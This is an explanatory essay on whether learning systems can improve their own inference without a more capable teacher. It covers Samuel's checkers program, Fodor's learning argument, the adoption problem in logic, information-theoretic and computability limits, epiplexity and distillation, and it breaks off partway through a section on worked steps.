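# Can a learning system improve its own inference without a more capable teacher?

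## What it means for a system to improve its own inference

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs whose behaviour changes with experience. In the most familiar arrangement, a teacher supplies that experience. For example, a person labels photographs or an expert writes out solutions to mathematics problems, and the program adjusts itself until its output resembles theirs. Self-improvement usually means that the program produces some of this material itself, by setting its own practice problems, grading its own answers or training on its own best attempts.

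The learner is the system that training is meant to improve. A teacher is any person or system outside the learner that supplies answers, worked steps or judgements, and a more capable teacher can already do what the learner cannot. Copying such a teacher is a well-understood way to improve. It stops working once the learner matches the best available teacher, and it is much less clear what can happen after that.

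The question is difficult partly because "self-improvement" covers very different things. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers by what the system improves: its behaviour while in use, the model itself through training, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process. They define "better" relative to some evaluator, so a system can improve by one measure without improving by another.

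### Inference and learning

Inference means computing an answer while the learner's stored state stays fixed, and learning means changing that state. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper is doing inference. If they practise until they no longer need the paper, they have learned.

In current AI the learner is usually a neural network, a mathematical function made up of many simple units that multiply, add and pass on numbers. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in that function, and they hold what the network has learned. Training changes them using a gradient, which lists how fast the error would rise or fall as each parameter increased. One step of training replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L(θ) is its gradient and η is a small step size.

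A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of existing text. The base model is the model before the training under study. It has already been trained on textbooks, worked solutions and arguments by people who could reason well, because pre-training text includes them.

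Michalski (1993), in *Inferential Theory of Learning as a Conceptual Basis for Multistrategy Learning*, equated learning with inferencing plus memorising, meaning that a learner has to derive something and then keep it. On Michalski's account, a neural network's prior knowledge lies in its structure and starting weights, and its learned knowledge usually lies only in the new values of the weights. The equation suggests that a system might teach itself by working something out slowly, storing the result and starting from there next time.

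Some systems have no clean boundary between learning and reasoning. The book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes NARS, a reasoning program in which every step of inference alters the memory, so "learning" and "reasoning" name the same process. Language models blur the boundary in other ways. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system. Some revise a draft with frozen weights and lose the gain when the episode ends. Others update their weights during use. The third kind are agents, models that run in a loop with tools and memory, which accumulate notes and skills outside the weights. Such an agent's stored state has to include its notes.

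### Three kinds of gain

Suppose three children take a test on adding two-digit numbers. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 such sums. One child has memorised many of them. Another has learned column addition, which needs only the hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. The third also uses column addition, but found it through a habit of trying small cases, guessing a pattern and checking the guess by counting. This child has also become quicker at finding methods this way.

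The test cannot distinguish between the children. If the first child has memorised 7,290 of the sums, the expected score on a random selection is 90 percent. A child who uses column addition and gets one sum in ten wrong also scores 90 percent, and the third child may too.

The memoriser has only a higher score. The child who uses column addition has a better inference procedure, meaning the steps by which a learner gets from a question to an answer. This child has acquired process knowledge, which is knowledge of how to reach an answer rather than of the answer itself. The child who has become quicker at finding methods also has a better learning procedure, the rule by which experience changes the learner.

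The child who memorised answers will fail a test of three-digit sums, while column addition works on numbers of any length. That test doesn't measure the third child's advantage. Measuring it would require starting all three children on something new, such as subtraction, and counting the practice problems each needs to reach a given score.

A system can get better at solving problems without getting better at learning. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, NARS usually gets better at solving problems with experience, but its ability to learn stays more or less the same because the design fixes that ability.

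Real learners combine these gains. Column addition, for example, is a procedure that relies on a hundred memorised single-digit sums. A score can also rise without any learning if the examiner allows more time. Similarly, a language model with the same parameters may do better if it writes out longer working before it answers. Such a gain results from training only if the training changed how the model uses the extra time.

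### Gaining knowledge and using it better

In the 1980s, Thomas Dietterich noticed that some programs clearly improved with practice but did not seem to acquire any knowledge. His paper *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986) starts from Allen Newell's way of describing programs. An observer ignores a program's internal workings and credits it with whatever goals and facts would make its behaviour rational, along with everything that follows logically from those facts. On this description, a chess player who knows the rules already knows the outcome of every possible game, although no physical machine could compute them all.

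LEX, a program for symbolic integration, was Dietterich's main example of improvement without new knowledge. It began with the standard operations of integral calculus and a search routine that would try them in every order, so with enough time and memory it could solve any solvable problem. With practice, it learned rules of thumb about when each operation was worth trying. These made it faster but did not change which integrals it could solve in principle. Dietterich called this symbol-level learning.

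MRS, a database program that draws logical conclusions, was the opposite case. Given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it could not determine whether Homer was mortal. It could do so after a user supplied the new knowledge that Homer was a man.

AQ11, a program that turned examples into general rules, was the awkward case. In one application it took 290 examples of diseased soybean plants and produced rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. Nobody had typed those rules in, and they do not follow logically from the examples, since other rules would fit the same plants. Dietterich called the step an inductive leap, and held that one could not predict which rules the program would produce from a description of it in terms of knowledge and rationality.

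In a later chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich sharpened the test by imagining that the program has unlimited computing resources before it acts. The program has learned at the knowledge level if what it can do under that condition changes over time, but not if only its speed changes.

The two kinds of learning need different things from outside the system. A program like LEX doesn't logically need a teacher, because everything it will ever achieve is already implicit in what it has. The gain from this kind of learning can still be enormous in practice, because real machines have limited resources and a proof that would take a billion years to find is useless. New facts about the world have to come from observing it, or from someone who has. Inductive leaps fall between these two cases. They can take a learner beyond its data, but Dietterich concluded that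 methods for making them must either rest on some principle of plausible reasoning or work well only in certain kinds of environment.

The test is harder to apply to language models because a model typically gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. With unlimited sampling, it would eventually produce the right answer to any question, along with every wrong one. Being able to produce the right answer doesn't mean the model can pick it out, which is one reason researchers fix the number of tries when they measure a model.

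Newell also warned, in a passage Dietterich quotes, that if rearranging a program's processing lets it do something it could not do before, we should expect that extra knowledge has come in, for instance from the programmer who did the rearranging. An account of what a learner achieved by itself therefore has to include the people who designed its training.

### What an outside party can supply

Outside help comes in several forms, and a learner may have some of them without the others.

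| Supply | In a lesson on addition | What the learner still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 47 + 38 = 85 | A method that produces them |
| Worked steps | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | How far the method extends |
| Verdicts of right or wrong | "85 is right" | The answer and the method |
| A checker or a set of rules | Counters to pile up and count | Attempts worth checking |
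| Tasks | A sheet of sums | Everything except what to work on |
| The training algorithm | "Practise, and keep what works" | Tasks, answers and a way to judge them |

These supplies differ greatly in how much information they give the learner. The sum of two two-digit numbers lies between 20 and 198, so there are 179 possible answers. Giving the learner the right one conveys at most log₂ 179, or about 7.5 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict on whether an attempt is right conveys at most one bit. If the attempt was wrong, the verdict rules out only that number and leaves 178.

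Verdicts have the advantage that giving them may take much less ability than producing the work being judged. A proof checker is a short program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, and it can pass a proof that it could never have found. Applying the rules of chess to determine who has won takes no skill at playing the game. A learner can therefore get a great deal of outside help without a more capable teacher.

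The useful question is what still improves as these supplies are taken away. Most published work stops well short of removing them all. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed keep a fixed, external evaluator. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least reliable, starting with formal checkers and ending with a system's unaided assessment of itself. They find that more reliable evaluators go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement.

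### Can a machine outplay its designer?

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised an early form of this question in his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" Ashby was interested in whether a machine could have a deeper strategy than its designer, not in whether it could win merely by calculating further. An old philosophical principle holds that an effect cannot contain more than its cause, which seems to imply that no machine can have more skill than its designer put into it.

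Ashby's answer was random variation plus selection. The machine varies its way of playing at random and keeps the variations that win. It can therefore find strategies that never occurred to its designer, much as natural selection produces well-adapted animals without anyone having planned them. The designer still supplies the rules of the game, the way to decide who won and the rule for selecting, but doesn't have to supply skill at chess. The argument shows that such improvement is possible, but it may be slow, since most random changes make a player worse.

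Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a working example by the end of the 1950s. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the balance of pieces. It then worked backwards from those scores, assuming each side would choose its best move. Samuel gave the program two ways to learn.

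One was rote learning, in which the program stored positions with the scores its look-ahead had produced. If the program normally looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position at the end of a new search, that position's score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Memorising therefore deepened the program's inference, although it had done nothing for the child's method of addition. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a significant improvement there would take at least twenty times as many positions.

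The other method, which he called generalisation, changed the scoring formula itself. The formula weighted 16 features at a time from a list of 38. The program played against itself as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. After its moves, Alpha compared the formula's score for an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. The target for learning therefore came from the program's own search, an idea that much later game-playing systems also used. If Alpha won a game, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically to get it out of a dead end.

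The first series of 28 games again shows that a score can be a poor measure of improvement. In successive groups of seven, Alpha won three, six, five and two games. Over the same period, Samuel described the play as going from "extremely poor" to close to that of "a better-than-average player". Alpha lost five of its last seven games while playing its best checkers, at least partly because Beta had been receiving Alpha's improvements.

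Samuel supplied the rules, the training algorithm and the list of features, and reported that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent features for itself. He also fixed the weight on piece advantage so that having more pieces always counted as good. With the sign reversed, the program would have become better and better at "give-away" checkers. A footnote adds that the fixed term tied the formula to the actual game. Without it, the formula would only have had to agree with its own look-ahead, which it could do by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

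The learning procedure improved too, but Samuel made those improvements himself. After the erratic first series he changed how fast the program brought in new features and how it assigned credit to earlier moves, among other things. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, though Samuel cautioned that the figures from the two series were not strictly comparable.

Arthur Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat its programmer at checkers. The result is real, but beating the programmer was a modest test. The program's famous 1962 win over the player Robert Nealey became exaggerated over time, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Samuel conceded in a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that a much improved program still could not outplay checkers masters.

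Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it, citing a checkers program that beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours. He ranked machines in levels, from those that follow a rigid policy to those whose policy improves with learning, and knew of no specific limit to how high they could go. But he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

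Samuel disagreed in the same journal that September. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or derive from them by rules the programmer specified. Four years later he told a reporter that his program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, records this view along with a prediction that people would one day write programs that modify their own rules, and even the way they modify them, but that no machine would do so until a person had shown it how.

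Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the program had done but meant different things by "put in". The rules of checkers determine the value of every position, so in Dietterich's sense perfect play was put into the machine along with the rules, and Samuel was right that the program added no new facts about the game. But nobody knew how to play perfectly, so Wiener was also right that the program ended up with a skill its designer lacked. Samuel's stronger claim, that a person must first understand whatever a machine is to do, fits his own experiment less well, because the program found workable signs and weights for the features on his list when he had not known the correct ones.

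## Arguments that a system cannot exceed its starting point

Samuel held that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it. Philosophers and mathematicians have made this idea more precise in arguments about concepts, rules of logic, information and computability. If any of these arguments showed that a system cannot improve its inference without a more capable teacher, there would be little point in looking at experiments.

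### Learning as a choice among hypotheses

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, made the best-known argument in a 1980 chapter from a debate between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Piaget thought that children pass through stages and that their thinking becomes more powerful at each one. Fodor replied that learning could not produce such a change:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and test that hypothesis against experience.
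2. A learner can form only those hypotheses that it can already express.
3. A more powerful logic can express things that a weaker one cannot.
4. Therefore, no learner can get from a weaker logic to a more powerful one by learning.

Suppose a child can join whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but has no concept of "all". The child can think "this raven is black and that raven is black" for as many ravens as it can name. To learn "all", it would have to test a hypothesis such as "'all ravens are black' is true when every raven is black", which already contains the missing concept. A list of ravens can't replace that concept, because there could always be another raven that isn't on the list.

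Fodor had an answer to the apparent counterexample of new words. The essay *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* uses the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Anyone who learns the word must already be able to think about green, blue and dates, the concepts it combines. According to *There are two different kinds of arguments for a Rationalist* (2014), Fodor thought that people had confused acquiring a concept with settling on a belief, and that theories of learning explained only how people settle on beliefs.

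The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the premise that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis. Her *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011) argues that children can build a system of representation more powerful than the ones they started with. Her main example is counting. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. They work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three", and eventually realise that each further word stands for one more thing. The words then let them represent exact numbers of any size. A defender of Fodor can object that a child who notices "one more each time" must already have had some idea of a next number, and this part of the dispute is hard to settle.

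A different response is that the set of available hypotheses can grow. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) argue in *The neural basis of cognitive development* that a developing brain builds new capacity for representation as it learns. Fodor could call this growth rather than learning, but the label makes little difference to whether a system can end up reasoning better than it did at the start.

The most useful reply to Fodor is that a learner can improve by finding better hypotheses among those it can already express, which is compatible with nearly all of his argument. A general-purpose programming language can express every computable procedure, but inventing the language does not produce a good chess program. A learner that can express all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) strings of 100 bits as programs may still not know which one plays chess well. Finding that program would be a large improvement, even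 though it was in the learner's hypothesis space from the start. Similarly, a neural network's fixed design determines which functions it can compute, and training only selects among them.

Fodor's argument also applies to learners that do have a teacher. A child who cannot form the hypothesis "every raven is black" cannot understand a teacher who states it. If the argument works, certain concepts must be innate or come from some process other than learning, but it doesn't follow that learners without teachers are worse off.

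The debate has continued for decades. Fodor says, in remarks reproduced by Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), that he has come to dislike the original argument, but only because he thinks he can reach the same conclusion without its most contentious premise. *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule, 2025) argues that people can learn something fundamentally new.

### Rules that a learner cannot take up by accepting them

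The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a related difficulty in lectures in 1974, one of which was published as *The Question of Logic* (Kripke, 2024). He argued against W. V. Quine's view that people could revise the laws of logic for the same reasons that they revise a scientific theory. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, developed the difficulty in a 2015 dissertation and named it the adoption problem.

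The usual example is universal instantiation, the rule that lets us infer "this is black" from "all ravens are black" and "this is a raven". Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, adapt Kripke's illustration. Someone believes that all ravens are black but doesn't see that this implies anything about a raven in a closed box. A friend tells them the principle that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The person accepts the principle but still doesn't know what colour the raven is.

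The person is stuck because using the principle would take the following step. All universal statements imply each of their instances. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement. So "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances. This has the same form as the inference about the raven, which is the one the person cannot make. In general terms:

1. To adopt a rule is to start reasoning by it because one has accepted a statement of it.
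2. To get from that statement to a particular case, one must draw an inference from it.
3. When the rule is universal instantiation, that inference is itself a case of universal instantiation.
4. Therefore, nobody who lacks the rule can adopt it.

Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", has the same problem, because a statement of the rule is itself an "if ... then".

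Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, doubt that following a rule always requires an inference from it. A tennis player who decides to come to the net after first serves and stay back after second serves can act on that decision without working it out again at every point. But Boghossian and Wright find another obstacle to teaching someone universal instantiation by stating it, because the principle itself contains the word "all". A person whose understanding of "all" doesn't include instantiation will read the principle in that weaker sense, and so won't learn instantiation from it.

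The person with the closed box has a patient, more capable teacher whom they trust. The adoption problem is therefore a limit on what a teacher can achieve by stating a rule. It does not rule out other ways of acquiring rules, and its defenders mostly accept this. Fairbank and Hlobil note that they need not deny that people can learn to reason logically. Boghossian and Wright see no obvious difficulty in a community slipping into a new habit of inference. Roitman and Marrero (2022), in *Revising the Limits of the Adoption Problem*, accept that people cannot adopt some principles but argue that they may still acquire them, for instance "through immersion".

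Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a skill, like riding a bicycle. They point out that an old mechanical calculator follows the rules of addition because of the way its parts move, although those rules aren't stated anywhere inside it. Similarly, our ancestors drew inferences for millions of years before any logician wrote down a principle. They say our ancestors got their rules largely from evolution and from picking up what worked. If that is right, whoever first reasoned by universal instantiation had no teacher who already reasoned that way.

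In *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, Lixandru (2025) suggests how someone might learn the meaning of "all" through a game of seeking and finding, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In a simple version, one player claims that all the ravens in a room are black, and the other wins by finding one that isn't. A player who keeps making false claims will keep losing. Lixandru also considers the objection that learning to play the game already requires universal instantiation.

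Training yourself is harder. Devitt first thought that someone could practise universal instantiation the way an athlete practises the high jump, by following instructions until the movements become automatic. Roberts convinced him that this doesn't work. In their joint paper, they explain that an instruction like "infer an instance from a universal statement you believe" doesn't tell the learner when to do so. They instead propose a coach who indicates when to infer what. Such a coach would be a more capable teacher, so it matters whether anything else could do the coach's job.

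Training by gradients is one candidate. Suppose a tiny network is given "all ravens are black; this box contains a raven" and answers "black" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is its only weight. If w starts at −2, p is about 12 percent. Somebody then opens the box and finds that the raven is black. If the error is −ln p, its gradient is −(1 − p), so a training step of size 1 adds 1 − p to w. Over three such boxes, p rises to 25, 41 and then 56 percent. The network never inferred anything from a statement of the rule. The training changed what it tends to do, using a correction that came from looking in the box.

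This toy network has learned only one answer. To acquire the rule, a network would need weights that also work for swans, coins and things it has never come across, and experiments would have to show whether training produces such weights. Even then, Padró would not count the process as adoption. She excludes training and "mere causal connections" because she thinks the learner should follow the rule solely because it accepts the principle. Fairbank and Hlobil report that defenders of the problem compare such changes to those caused by a pill or a blow to the head. But a pill has no tendency to make anyone's inferences more accurate, whereas a gradient step depends on the error and normally reduces it if the step is small enough. Training can therefore improve inference even if it isn't what philosophers mean by adopting a logic.

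The problem may also have little bearing on language models. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that it doesn't affect any significant revision of logic. As Fairbank and Hlobil explain this view, anyone who can speak a language in which words combine to form new sentences already has the skills needed to take up a formal rule.

### Information that computation cannot add

Information theory seems to offer a more direct proof. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits that X provides about W. If a learner knows X and computes Y from it, the data processing inequality guarantees that

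I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Suppose someone draws a playing card and tells the learner only that it is red. The four suits were equally likely, so the learner began with 2 bits of uncertainty about the suit. Two suits remain, which leaves 1 bit, so learning the color provided 1 bit of information. The learner can now write any amount of text about red cards and train on it, but it will still name the right suit only half the time.

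The algorithmic counterpart concerns individual objects rather than probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any computable transformation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. If the data take 1,000 bits to describe and the transformation takes 200, the result has a complexity of at most about 1,200 bits, even if it fills a library.

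These results suggest the following argument:

1. A learner computes whatever it generates for itself from what it already has.
2. Computation cannot add information.
3. A learner cannot improve without more information.
4. Therefore, a learner cannot improve by training on what it generates for itself.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) tests this reasoning against AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are simple to describe, and AlphaZero used no human games. Yet training produced megabytes of weights, and AlphaZero played better than any person. By the standard measures, those weights contain hardly any more information than the short program that produced them. The paper concludes that these measures don't capture whatever AlphaZero gained, because they assume an observer with unlimited computing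 power.

A smaller game shows why that assumption matters. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The rules alone determine the best first move, but the game can be played in 223,317 ways, and a player who looks only a few moves ahead won't find that move by search. If the same player works through small piles first, they will find that piles of 4, 8 and 12 are lost for whoever has to move. This suggests leaving the opponent a multiple of four, so the right first move is to take one stone. The player learned nothing about the world from these calculations, but they can now find the move by dividing the size of the pile by four.

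Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can get out of data. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data X and finishes within a time limit T. They then choose the program P\* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program, so it measures what the program fails to predict. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of the data, and the other term, evaluated at P\*, is their time-bounded entropy. A thousand fair coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any program can. The sequence 010101... has little of either. Data have high epiplexity only if they contain patterns that take a long program to describe and that this program can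 use to make predictions within the time limit.

Under these definitions, computation can add information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. If a 128-bit seed produces 10,000 bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is still 128 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly the full difference in length, here about 9,900 bits. They also prove that the output's epiplexity stays close to constant, so a learner would have almost nothing to learn from the extra bits.

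Whether a computation produces structure or only noise depends on the details. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of these, so eight bits specify the whole rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given a random starting row:

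| Rule | What happened in training | What the data contained |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict almost perfectly | Little randomness and little structure |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Much randomness and almost no structure |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Some randomness and much structure |

The three rules are equally long and take the same amount of computation to run. Finzi and colleagues advise anyone generating training data to avoid transformations that are easy to undo, such as rule 15, but rule 30 shows that being hard to undo isn't enough.

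The order of the data can also matter. In another experiment, they trained models on records of chess games. Some models saw the moves followed by the final position, which is easy to work out by playing through the moves. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The harder order left more that the models couldn't predict, but it also had higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, probably because models trained with little compute learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

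The mathematical support for high epiplexity is weaker than these experiments might suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they can guarantee is only logarithmic in the size of the data, far less than trained networks appear to extract. Their larger figures are estimates from training runs. The simplest estimate adds up the gap between the model's error and its final error over the course of training. They also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure a model learns will be useful for any particular task. For example, a model might learn a lot about rule 54 that doesn't help it with anything else.

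So the argument goes wrong because improvement does not always require more information in Shannon's or Kolmogorov's sense. A system needs more information to get better at guessing the suit of a card, but not to get better at the game with 21 stones.

### What self-revision cannot compute

A system that rewrites its own code might seem to escape any limit that applied to the original code. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that in one respect it cannot. Lu writes A for the resources from which the system can get answers, such as a database. The class C(A) contains every yes-or-no problem that some program with access to A can solve, however long it takes. The argument is then short:

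1. The system's complete state includes its problem-solver, its data, its training code, its evaluator and the part that revises all of these.
2. Each revision is itself a computation that uses only A.
3. A single program with access to A can therefore simulate the system's whole history, including every revision it makes to its own method of revision.
4. Therefore, any problem that the system ends up solving was already in C(A).

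One consequence concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Likewise, no program with access to A can answer it correctly for every program with access to A, and self-revision cannot remove this limit.

Lu stresses that the theorem does not limit practical improvement. C(A) puts no limit on time or memory, so it includes perfect chess and many other things that no existing machine can do. Lu gives the example of an agent that has a slow method for solving a problem and gradually stores the answers in a table. The range of questions it can answer quickly may grow forever, even though the problem was in C(A) from the start.

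A system that teaches itself also has the same limit as one that learns from a larger language model. If the larger model runs on a computer and always answers within a computable number of steps, access to it adds nothing to C(A), though it may save the learner an enormous amount of time. Only information that the learner could not have computed from A can enlarge C(A).

### When a learner can do without its teacher

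Lu also asks when a learner can stop consulting its teacher and still be certain of answering every future question correctly. In one example, the teacher's rule consists of three hidden bits. Applying the rule to a whole number means multiplying each of its last three binary digits, starting from the lowest, by the matching hidden bit and adding the results. The answer is 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. There are eight possible rules, and the true one is (1,1,0).

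| Number | Last three digits, lowest first | Answer under (1,1,0) | Answer under (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner asks about 3 and 5, and the answers eliminate all but two of the eight rules, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1). It then asks about 6 but learns nothing new. The digits of 6 are the sums of the digits of 3 and 5, counting 1 + 1 as 0, so its answer must be the sum of their answers. A rule that fits all three answers could still be wrong about half of all numbers. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, it finds out which rule is correct and can then answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

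Lu's procedure lets the learner rewrite the part of itself that proposes questions. A check that the learner cannot rewrite rejects any question whose answer the learner could already work out, and supplies a better question if necessary. Three hidden bits give eight possible rules, and the learner never needs more than three answers to identify the correct one. No self-revision can guarantee success with fewer, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four rules.

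The guarantee requires knowing in advance that the answer depends only on the last three digits, and how it depends on them. Lu proves that no general procedure can always supply such a specification, even when there are only two candidate programs. Suppose one candidate always outputs 0. The other takes a number t, runs some third program for t steps, and outputs 1 if that program has stopped by then. If the third program never stops, the two candidates always agree. If it does stop, they disagree from some point on. If a procedure could always produce a finite list of test inputs guaranteed to separate any two candidates that differ, we could run the second candidate on that list. A 1 anywhere would show that the third program stops, and all 0s would show that it never does. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

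This limit applies to a fully general method, but many particular cases are easy. For the three-digit rule, the specification follows from the definition. If someone guarantees that the candidates all differ from one another, a program can search for inputs on which they disagree.

Most uses also don't require certainty. Lu compared several stopping rules on simulated tasks of this kind, aiming to keep errors to 2 percent or less. In one condition, where nearly all inputs came from a limited range, a learner that checked itself against fresh answers from the teacher could stop consulting it in about 91 percent of tasks, with an average error rate of about 0.3 percent. A learner that waited for proof, using whatever inputs happened to arrive, could stop in only about 5 percent. Stopping once predictions settled down was riskier. In a condition where unusual inputs were more common, a learner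 using that rule stopped with too high an error rate in 193 of 600 tasks.

Lu also tested whether a learner benefits from revising how it chooses questions. After changing which inputs were common, Lu measured the share of inputs whose answers the learner could already be sure of. Over the period before the learner finished, this share averaged about 9 percent with the old way of choosing questions and 50 percent with the revised one. But a standard method that picked the most informative question each time reached 53 percent with far less computation.

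### What the limits leave open

A learner still has to get new facts about the world from outside, and it cannot make an uncomputable problem computable by rewriting itself. A more capable teacher could help with missing facts, but so could measurement or direct observation.

Neither limit prevents a learner from reasoning better with the computing power it has, as LEX did when it learned which operations were worth trying. The arguments do not establish that any particular training process will find better methods, or how much computation that would take.

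## Learning by matching a teacher's responses

The most common way to train a neural network is response matching, which means showing the network the response a teacher would give and adjusting its weights to make that response more likely. In pre-training, for example, the teachers are the people who wrote the existing text, and the response is the next token they wrote. Students sometimes outdo the teachers they copy, though copying may seem the least promising way to do so. How much a student learns depends on whether the teacher shows only answers or also the steps that lead to them.

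### Targets, losses and gradients

Suppose a language model has read "2 + 3 =" and can write only three tokens, "4", "5" and "6". The network computes a score z for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The teacher's response is "5", so the target p puts probability 1 on "5" and 0 on the other tokens. The cross-entropy loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target:

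L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ.

With a single correct token, this is just −ln of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave "5" a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.20. The gradient for each score has a very simple form, the predicted probability minus the target probability:

∂L/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ.

| Token | Probability before | Target | Gradient | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
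| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.15 |

The last column shows the result of moving each score against its gradient with a step size of 1. The loss falls to about 0.57. In a real network, the scores depend on millions or billions of weights, and backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute how much each weight contributed to the loss.

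This feedback contains the response the network should have given, but not a method for reaching it. Any change to the weights that makes "5" more likely reduces the loss, whether the network is memorizing this one sum or learning to add.

A teacher can convey more by giving probabilities instead of a single answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match the probabilities of larger ones, a method they called distillation. In their example, a good network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the difference reflects what the network has learned about how things look. Both networks divide their scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so the small ones count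 for more, while one below 1 concentrates them on the most likely response.

On a test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors and a smaller student network made 146. The student made only 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student answered "3" far too rarely, but after they raised its overall tendency to give that answer, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probability that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. They used the test results to choose the size of the correction, so the 98.6 percent figure is somewhat inflated.

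### Answers and worked steps

A teacher can also write out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought when a language model produces it. The loss stays the same, but the target becomes longer. The network learns to predict each token of the working from the question and the tokens before it. During training, it usually sees the teacher's earlier steps, even where its own would have been wrong. This is called teacher forcing.

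The parity problem shows how much difference the steps can make. Suppose the input is eight bits, 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, and the teacher has secretly chosen four positions. The answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. If the positions are 1, 4, 5 and 7, they hold 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is odd. A learner that has found three of the four positions and ignores the last will be right only half the time on random inputs.

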